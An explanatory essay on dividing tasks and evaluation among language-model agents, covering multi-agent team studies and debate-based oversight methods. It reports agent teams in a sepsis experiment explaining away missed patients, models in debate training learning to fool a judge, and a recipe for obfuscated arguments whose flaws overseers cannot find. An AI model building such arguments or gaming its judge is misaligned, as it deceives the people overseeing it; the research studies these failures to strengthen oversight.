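The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, work out each move, and the system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

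Each copy received the rules, a general strategy, the positions of all 20 disks and the last move. It returned the next move and the new positions, both of which went to the next copy. It didn't receive the earlier moves or need them, because the positions contain everything about the past that matters. So every copy did see the whole situation, which was small enough to fit in a short message.

Voting took care of random mistakes. The system collected answers to each step until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If an answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of getting all s steps right with a required lead of k votes is

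[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong. With a single vote per step, the system would almost certainly fail. If an answer needed a lead of two votes to be accepted, the system would have a 35% chance of finishing without an error. A lead of three would raise that to 99.9%.

The formula assumes that copies make independent mistakes, and here they nearly did. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. A few steps were unusually difficult, though, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, because copies that produced such answers often made mistakes on the same step.

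Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan by writing the strategy into every prompt and deciding that each step would be one move. A model could probably have supplied this strategy, since models often suggest it when asked. But the researchers deliberately tested only execution, which they distinguish from the insight needed to devise a plan. They report promising early results with agents that decide for themselves how to split long multiplications, and leave open which important tasks can't be divided this way.

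### Who talks to whom

Most jobs are less tidy than a puzzle. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

In an independent team, the agents worked alone, and the system joined their outputs together without comparing them. In a central team, an orchestrator handed out the work and checked what came back. In a peer team, the agents debated with each other. These are the average success rates on five of the six sets, some of them worked out from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report:

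| Task | One agent | Independent team | Central team | Peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings, and neither has to wait for the other. The independent team, which had no integrator, achieved about 70% of the central team's gain over a single agent.

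Crafting is hard to divide because each action depends on the last. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting. A central team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The team spent its budget on messages that the job hardly needed, so a bigger budget might have reduced the loss.

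The central and peer teams beat the independent team on all five tasks in the table. On a sixth task, which involved typing commands into a computer terminal, the central team did worse than the independent one. The central team had no consistent advantage over the peer team, so communication between agents seems to matter more than having one in charge. The independent team is a weak comparison, though, because no agent in it even chose between conflicting answers.

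An orchestrator did help with one kind of mistake, failing to use something the team had already established. The rate was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in peer teams and 8.3% in central teams. Single agents had the whole history of the task in one place but still made this mistake 15.8% to 25.2% of the time, so having the facts in view didn't guarantee that an agent would use them. A second look from an orchestrator seems to have caught some of the omissions.

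When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web task, teams with strong workers and a weaker orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weaker workers. That task mostly involves finding things, and a weaker model may be good enough to combine what the workers find.

Teams also use more computation as they grow. Kim and colleagues estimate that doubling a large team more than triples the number of turns it takes. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the amount of text processed per agent fell until a team had about eight agents and then rose, although this doesn't measure the quality of the team's work. Teams also tended to add little once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This rule is based on only six sets of tasks, but if it holds, teams will become less useful for work like this as models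 get stronger.

### Four agents, each with a clue

In Kim and colleagues' tasks, an agent could often look up information it was missing. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests agents that can't. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks modelled on the hidden-profile experiments with people, in which each member of a group knows something the others don't.

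In one task, four agents choose a place of shelter. They all know that they can go to a city across a bridge, where hotels are ready, a town through a tunnel, where volunteers are waiting, or a school on a hill, where there is little privacy. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the school. An agent that knows only one of these facts has much less reason to think it matters.

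Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single model given all the facts. The best group, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while a single copy given all the facts reached 98.1%.

These figures overstate how much splitting information lowers accuracy in ordinary work. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 nearly always got it right with all the facts and nearly always got it wrong with only some of them. But this selection doesn't explain why discussion didn't close the gap. On three of the tasks, discussion closed about half of the gap for groups of people and less than a third of it for groups of GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts.

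To find out where the groups went wrong, Li, Naito and Shirado tried several changes on 18 tasks:

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarises the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts go to the whole group at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but they had difficulty sharing them. GPT-4.1 groups that were told to share all their information still got only 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried this. The secretary comes closest to the usual idea of an integrator, but it could summarise only what the others had chosen to mention, which didn't help GPT-4.1 groups much.

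In the structured exchange, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent sums up the evidence and votes. No agent has an overview at the start, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs. With GPT-4.1, this worked almost as well as sharing all the information. So a well-designed procedure can replace much of an integrator's work here, as it did in Cascade.

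It worked partly because the agents had few facts to choose from. Two rounds are enough to mention up to four facts, but a 400-word intelligence report contains many more.

More discussion wasn't a good substitute for structure. GPT-4.1 groups did worse after 20 rounds than after 15. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though each size was tested on only a few tasks. Adding one agent that argued against the others doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on the three tasks but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

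Poor training may explain some of this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes many agent teams at the time as based on fancy prompts, and predicts that this will change. If companies train models to volunteer information that other agents lack, groups may need less structure. *Consilience* (2026) still describes the available methods as partial solutions.

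### Reading on request

Even a model with a very large context window will sometimes face more text than it can read. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model work on a text that it never reads as a whole. The text is stored in a programming environment, and the top model, called the root, is at first told only its length, its opening and how to access the rest. The root writes short programs that search the text, split it and send pieces to other copies of a model with a question about each. The programs store the answers, and the root reads as much of them as it needs.

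This is very close to the pointers in Ought's 2018 design. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a strict version in which each copy of the model sees only its own sub-problem and returns only the answer.

The most telling result comes from a task where the model has to find the pairs of entries in a long list that meet some condition, so almost any entry could matter to any other. The list is 32,000 tokens long, which fits easily into GPT-5's context window, but GPT-5 scored only 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly. The recursive version scored 58 with one level of helpers and 76 with three, although no copy saw the whole list.

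Some of this gain came from being able to write programs. GPT-5 scored 28.4 with the list in its window and access to programs and helpers. It scored 43.9 without helpers when the list was outside its window. So for this task, having everything in view was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score.

The pairs were manageable because the condition for a match was known in advance, as it was with the phone numbers sorted by their final digits. Helpers can label each entry separately, and a program can then match the labels, however many pairs there are.

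The method also works on collections that no model could read at once. With 1,000 documents, totalling six to 11 million tokens, the recursive system answered 91.3% of questions that required combining several documents. A system that read the documents in turn and kept summarising them got 70.5%, though it used a weaker model for the summaries. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file did slightly better than both, at 94%. Being able to go back to the original text was probably the important thing, and crowd workers in the later steps of the terrorist investigation couldn't do that.

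The root still has to plan. Zhang and colleagues tested this on hard reasoning problems made of connected sub-problems:

| Method, using GPT-5.2 | All problems | Mathematics | Computer science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, answering directly | 38.7% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% |
| Recursive system | 50.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 86.7% |
| Recursive system with hints on how to divide the problem | 65.6% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% |

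The recursive system did far worse than a single model in mathematics and computer science without hints, but with hints it did better in both. The hints contained no information about the answers for the root to use, so the improvement must have come from better planning. But people wrote the hints, and as with the Towers of Hanoi, it is unclear who would write them for an unfamiliar problem.

### Two companies and their products

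In 2025, two companies that sell AI agents published opposite advice. Both were describing their own products, and neither published a controlled comparison like Kim and colleagues'.

In June of that year, Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* described a lead agent that sends sub-agents to look into different aspects of a question. Each sub-agent has its own context window and condenses what it finds for the lead. *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, a summary by the software company ZenML, reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from reading more, though dividing the work was still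 useful if it was the only practical way to read so much.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams in the same month. *Context Engineering* (2025), a blog post about the argument, gives its two principles. Agents should share their full working history as well as individual messages, and every action carries implicit decisions that may conflict with another agent's. In *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan compared splitting a task to a game of telephone. His example was a copy of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the scenery and another draws the bird, each has to choose a style without knowing the other's choice, as the card game's poets did.

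The advice differs partly because it concerns different kinds of work. LangChain observed in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* that reading is easier to divide than writing, and that Anthropic's sub-agents mostly read while the writing happens in one place. LangChain sells tools for building agents, but its point fits the independent evidence. Two agents can read different filings without interfering with each other, but two agents changing the same program can easily make it inconsistent.

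Cognition has since moved partway towards Anthropic's position. In April 2026, it said that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific tasks. These include reviewing code and running week-long projects under a hierarchy of agents, according to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*. Agents still had trouble delegating well and telling each other what they needed to know.

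### Everyone could look, but few did

A team can have a planner with access to everything and still go wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching enough cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on the test data. The researchers wanted to see which goal the models would sacrifice.

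Either a single agent built the program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders. The manager had the full task description and could read every file. The coders could also run the whole program, and all the agents knew both goals. Even so, the team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with two other recent models, and five points or less with two less capable ones.

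Agents in the team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Some passed it to another agent or explained it away. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

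They tried several remedies. The manager could name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file. The manager could also write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. Here are the average gains over the ordinary team, before and after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it:

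| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The lead seems to have helped mainly by making sure somebody tested the program and acted on the results. The document hardly changed the rate of testing, and probably helped by making each coder more cautious. Only the lead and the document together worked reliably across models. The gain from a group chat wasn't statistically significant, and having agents review each other's work was also unreliable, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

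One of the weaker remedies made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. Another required coders to report any concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. Neither reliably closed the gap. The second is much like the panic button that crowd researchers suggested, and it is weak because a coder who never runs the whole program won't have a concern to report.

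These results call for some caution. The team's programs saved money by missing patients, so the experiment measures which goal the agents favoured, not how well they worked. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour knew each run's final result, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's team was only three points worse than a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap than in the first. All the models were Anthropic's. But combining the lead and the document was also the most reliable remedy in the second task, and a similar combination worked best when teams wrote business proposals with ethical problems.

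### Knowing, planning and being accountable

An integrator can help a group in at least three ways: by knowing more than the others, by planning the work, or by being accountable for the result. A single agent with the whole job does all three, so comparing it with a team can't show which of the three the team lacked.

Having more information made the biggest difference in HiddenBench. Accuracy rose to over 90% when every agent had all the facts, without a better plan or anyone in charge. But there were few facts, and the conclusion was fairly easy to draw once they were together. In the task about pairs, GPT-5 failed almost completely even though it was given every entry. So one agent that reads everything is a good solution for 15 intelligence reports, but it is much less certain to work for a large collection with many connections.

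Planning helped across a wider range of tasks, including the Towers of Hanoi, the structured exchange and the hard reasoning problems. A planner doesn't have to read all the material. The root of a recursive system can start with little more than a question and the length of the text. But people did much of the planning in these successes, and the crafting teams show that a bad division of the work can be worse than none. Groups of models that could divide unfamiliar problems well would need an integrator much less, but in the experiments so far, models have done this only some of the time.

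The sepsis experiment is the best evidence for accountability. The safety lead was one of the eight coders and had no special source of information. Being responsible for the whole program gave the lead a reason to run it, and the lead found the missed patients by doing so.

These differences matter for factored cognition because the tree is limited to what one node can read only if one node has to know everything. A planner or an accountable agent can oversee much more than it reads, as long as it can find out what it needs.

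The safety lead could find out easily because the team had patient records with the right answers attached, so the lead could run the program and count the missed cases. An agent responsible for naming the terrorists' target would have no such test. If a team reported that the target was Springfield, Virginia, the agent could check that the argument was consistent and every quotation accurate, and still not discover that one of the terrorists had a second name and a pass to the stock exchange.

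## Can evaluation be split when the fault lies in how the parts fit together?

Most of the workers discussed so far had to produce something. People who oversee AI systems often have to evaluate instead: they must decide whether to trust a long argument, program or plan that a system has already written, perhaps without the time to read it all or the skill to write it themselves. If many small checks could show whether to trust it, factored cognition would be useful for safety even if divided workers never produced anything good themselves.

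### One flaw can be enough

An argument usually fails if one necessary step fails, so a checker who finds a mistake in step 3 can reject the argument without reading the rest. A checker's job is also to doubt, whereas most workers investigating the terrorist plot accepted whatever earlier workers passed on to them.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, the chance of finding an existing conflict is at least 1/J. With 100 requirements, that chance could be as low as 1%. But 100 helpers who each checked a different requirement would be certain to find the conflict if they made no mistakes.

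Helpers will make some mistakes, and each extra check gives a good schedule another chance to fail. If each helper wrongly reports a conflict 1% of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 100 checks only 37% of the time. Asking a second helper to confirm each reported conflict would raise this to 99%, if the helpers' mistakes are independent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that small checks can meet targets for both kinds of error when one big check with the same total effort can't, but only if each small check is easier by enough to make up for the smaller effort spent on it.

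Another reason the schedule is easy to divide is that the organiser starts with a list of requirements, which a research argument doesn't have. "No speaker is in two rooms at once" concerns how the parts fit together, but somebody will check it because it is on the list.

### A word that changes its meaning

Suppose a report argues that a new drug gets patients back to work sooner, and five people check one step each.

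| Step | Claim | What the checker sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trial assigned 400 patients at random to the drug or to usual care | The trial's methods | True |
| 2 | Patients on the drug recovered after six days on average, and the others after nine | The dates when patients left hospital | True |
| 3 | The difference is too large to be due to chance | The trial's statistics | True |
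| 4 | People who have recovered can safely go back to work | An older study of people whose lungs worked normally again | True |
| 5 | So the drug lets patients go back to work safely three days sooner | Steps 1 to 4, without the evidence for them | Follows |

In step 2, "recovered" means that a patient has left hospital. In step 4, it means that the patient's lungs work normally. Both meanings are reasonable, but each step's checker sees only one of them. The fifth checker sees the word twice but neither definition. All five approve the argument, although its conclusion doesn't follow. More checkers per step wouldn't help, because voting removes random mistakes but can't supply missing information.

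Now suppose each checker gets two steps. Five steps make ten pairs, and the checker who gets steps 2 and 4 can spot the problem if the evidence comes with them. Without it, this checker would just see the same word twice. An argument of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs, and some faults show up only when three steps are seen together.

Someone who reads the whole report sees both definitions and can work out how much the difference matters. The trial may have measured lung function a month later and found the two groups alike, or found the drug group well ahead, which would support a better argument. The checker who sees only two steps can report that the definitions differ, but not whether the difference matters. However, someone reading the whole report can easily forget a definition from page 3 by page 30.

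Somebody could find the fault with less work, and without reading the argument, by asking all five checkers what "recovered" means in their step and comparing the answers. But they would have to suspect that word or follow a procedure of asking about every important term. Such a procedure is realistic, since researchers know this kind of fault well. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in academic papers, lists inconsistent definitions of a central concept as an error type.

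*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a similar remedy for debates in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge. Dishonest debaters would make an ambiguous statement and later settle on whichever meaning suited them. If the debaters are AI systems, the organisers can save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it has to choose a meaning without knowing which one would help.

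### Ought's judges

Ought used film reviews to test splitting an evaluation among human judges. Some judges saw one subclaim with quotations for and against it. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and had to say how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each argument had about four steps, and seven or eight people on average judged each step. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, the judges' combined verdicts rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only ten of the 24 true ones. These verdicts were correct for 69% of the claims, compared with 51% if every claim had been rejected.

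Even this modest result depended on the rule for combining judgements, which Ought chose after seeing the data. Under that rule, a step failed if roughly the most sceptical judge gave it a chance of 23% or less. Two other rules got 59% and 55% right. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so a small change in the rule could change many verdicts. Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject a true claim. If steps failed independently, a 19% chance of failure per step would reject more than half of the true claims.

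Under a more lenient rule, nine false claims got through. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims were about the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic view of history. The person writing the rebuttal couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was no sentence to quote.

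Other mistakes depended on text that the judges couldn't see. One argument that a film was about high-school activists relied on quotations about "kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review, such as a character's college degree, showed that the activists were older, but these were hard to fit into a short quotation. True claims could also be hard to support, because a paragraph could make it clear that the reviewer liked a film even if no single sentence in it did.

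Ought concluded that divided judging could tell some good arguments from bad ones but was brittle. It hoped that larger trees and rebuttals with explanations would help. The experiment didn't establish that two levels of argument worked better than one, and Ought's own staff wrote claims to suit the format. It also can't show how much dividing the work hurt the judging, because no group of judges read a whole argument.

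### Models that check the parts or the whole

Researchers have since made that comparison in experiments with language models. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took accurate summaries of books and television episodes and changed the order of events, so that each statement was still true but together they told a false story. In their example, a woman leaves a man after he is violent, and later dates someone else. The altered version suggests that her dating someone else provoked the violence.

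GPT-4o mini scored 64 at telling the accurate summaries from the altered ones when it read them whole, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 50 when it checked their statements one at a time. Reading the whole helped, but not much. Zheng and colleagues then added a separate check on the order of events, which beat the existing piecemeal methods by more than 8%. Like the question about "recovered", this check works because somebody knew what kind of fault to look for.

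Checkers can also divide the work by type of error instead of by section. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 research papers. The errors ranged from typos to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper. Their system, Skepthical, has specialist modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems. It found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 working alone with detailed instructions. In machine learning papers, Skepthical found 77% and GPT-5.5 found 81%, but the difference wasn't significant.

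Skepthical's clearest advantage was in astrophysics citations, where it found 47% of the errors and no other system found more than 27%, probably because it had to fetch and read the cited papers. On general problems, which included the contradictory abstracts, it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 in both fields. Specialists therefore don't have to be worse at finding faults in how the parts fit together, as long as one of them has the job of reading the whole paper. Skepthical also used models from three companies, which may account for some of its success.

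Smaller questions can make weak checkers much more useful. *PremiseCheck* (2026) splits a reviewer's comment about a paper into the premises behind it, and a model checks each premise against the paper. Four models scored 50 to 57 when they judged whole comments, where guessing would score 50. When they checked premises instead, they came within a point of GPT-5.5's score for whole comments. A comment is short, so splitting it probably lost little.

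How a system combines the checks affects whether it catches a wrong answer. In *FineVerify* (2026), models split a question into requirements and checked possible answers against each one. Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers still passed 81% of the checks. A system that judged answers by the share of checks passed could easily accept such an answer, although one failed requirement is enough to rule it out.

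Dividing the questions doesn't always help, either. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in its logic. A reviewer that worked through a tree of questions found 19% of the errors, while two others using the same model found 15% and 21%. The paper's own reviewer found 27%, and mostly missed inconsistent numbers and mistakes about cause and effect.

### Duplicates, contradictions and gaps

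Taxonomies and articles made by crowds often have duplicates, contradictions and omissions. A checker who sees one part at a time can catch only some of these.

| Fault | Checker with one part | Checker with two parts | Other ways to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories with the same meaning | No | Yes, with the right pair | Read the list of categories, or count shared items |
| Two sections that contradict each other | No | Yes, with the right pair | Read the whole article |
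| A section that contradicts its source | Yes, with the source | Yes, with the source | |
| Something important left out | Rarely | Rarely | Start from the sources, or from a list of what should be there |

Omissions are the hardest faults to detect, because no part of the text is wrong. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had models compare answers with a fuller reference answer. Some of the answers covered only half of the reference's content. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these as incomplete when it listed the claims in the answer and checked each one, about 47% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 87% when it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each of them in the answer. The model had both texts in full every time, so the gap between 16% and 87% came from which text's claims it listed. For answers that contradicted the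 reference, checking the answer's own claims worked at least as well as judging the answer as a whole.

Usually there is no reference answer, and omissions are then hard to find even for a reviewer who reads everything. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models reviewing work in a fresh session found 48% of factual errors and 37% of inconsistencies, but only 19% of missing items.

A crowd could still divide the search for omissions by giving each checker one source passage and asking whether the finished article left out anything important from it. That would probably catch a missing warning about using a plunger after a chemical drain cleaner, because the warning looks important by itself. It wouldn't catch the missing stock exchange, because the checker with the report on Devon Citopper's job would have no reason to object.

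### Flaws that nobody can find

These are mostly honest mistakes, but an AI system that is rewarded for convincing people may learn to produce arguments whose flaws are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano saw such arguments in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

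Their simplest example uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which.

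Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, but they describe a general recipe that is harder to recognise. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is true, it is the second, and otherwise it is the first. The debater can defend each step in the same way with a new statement, which makes four steps with one false, then eight with one false, and so on. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 steps is false, so an opponent who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

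The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because sound ones can be just as long. A dishonest opponent can always object that a sound argument probably has a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, one side that trusts it and another that can't point to a specific mistake.

In this recipe, unlike in the argument about the drug, the fault lies within a single step. A tree with 1,024 helpers could find it by giving each helper one step, if the steps were easy enough to judge. But the helpers would have to be extremely reliable. If they wrongly rejected one sound step in 1,000, they would accept a sound argument of this length only 36% of the time. There would also be over a million steps after 20 rounds. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust to a few mistakes.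 They think many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

They expect iterated amplification to have the same problem. Its trees could include sub-questions that the model can't answer, and nobody could tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't need to find the flaw. A debate goes like this:

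1. Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits the case for her answer into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
4. Alice splits that subclaim in turn, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

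Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. The number of points depends on the size of the error, which is measured against Bob's own later estimates in the earlier rounds and against the person's judgement at the end.

Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can still beat the argument without locating the mistake by saying that exactly one of the ten is false, which means that her conclusion is certainly wrong.

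Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win, and that a suitable Bob can make lying unprofitable on average. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- An honest Alice can correctly answer every sub-question that her argument raises.
- The person's judgements at the end are right.
- Each round has only a few subclaims. Every extra one multiplies Bob's work by about eight.
- The argument is stable, so small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

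A claim is stable with a number ρ if, whenever the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, the claim that most studies find a drug effective is stable with ρ = 4 if two-thirds of them do. A chain of ten necessary steps has ρ = 10, because if each step had a 10% chance of being the one that failed, the conclusion would always fail. Training needs roughly ρᵈ debates of d rounds to get a useful signal. For three rounds, that is 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10.

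If an honest Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish her argument from a false one of the same kind. They suggest that computer-checked proofs could handle mathematical chains, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

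The result addresses hidden flaws much better than it addresses terms whose meaning shifts. It assumes that each subclaim is a precise question with one right answer, and that a fixed rule combines the answers. The argument about the drug doesn't meet these conditions, because "recovered" has two meanings and the rule for combining the steps works only if the word has one.

### Debates between real models

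The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small models of one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages, and it didn't work. In a sample debate, Bob's probabilities stayed near 50% and Alice's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and how models learn in training, and they don't regard the result as a refutation of the theory. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, though they accept that small models and shallow debates probably contributed. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.

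A simpler form of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton had one model solve mathematics problems and another criticise the solutions, while a third judged the full exchange. Without the critic, the first model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy soon peaked and fell. Adding the critic raised accuracy to a higher level, where it stayed, and closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

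The critic also learned tricks, such as writing in capitals and insisting that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Accuracy collapsed in early runs, so the researchers limited how much of the critic's output the judge could see. The judge also has to be fairly capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

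The judge in these mathematics debates read everything, so the debates don't show that a judge can work from one part. But a good critic could make this possible for some faults in how the parts fit together. In the drug argument, a critic only has to put the two definitions of "recovered" side by side for a judge who has read nothing else to see that they differ. The critic still has to have read both steps and noticed the change.
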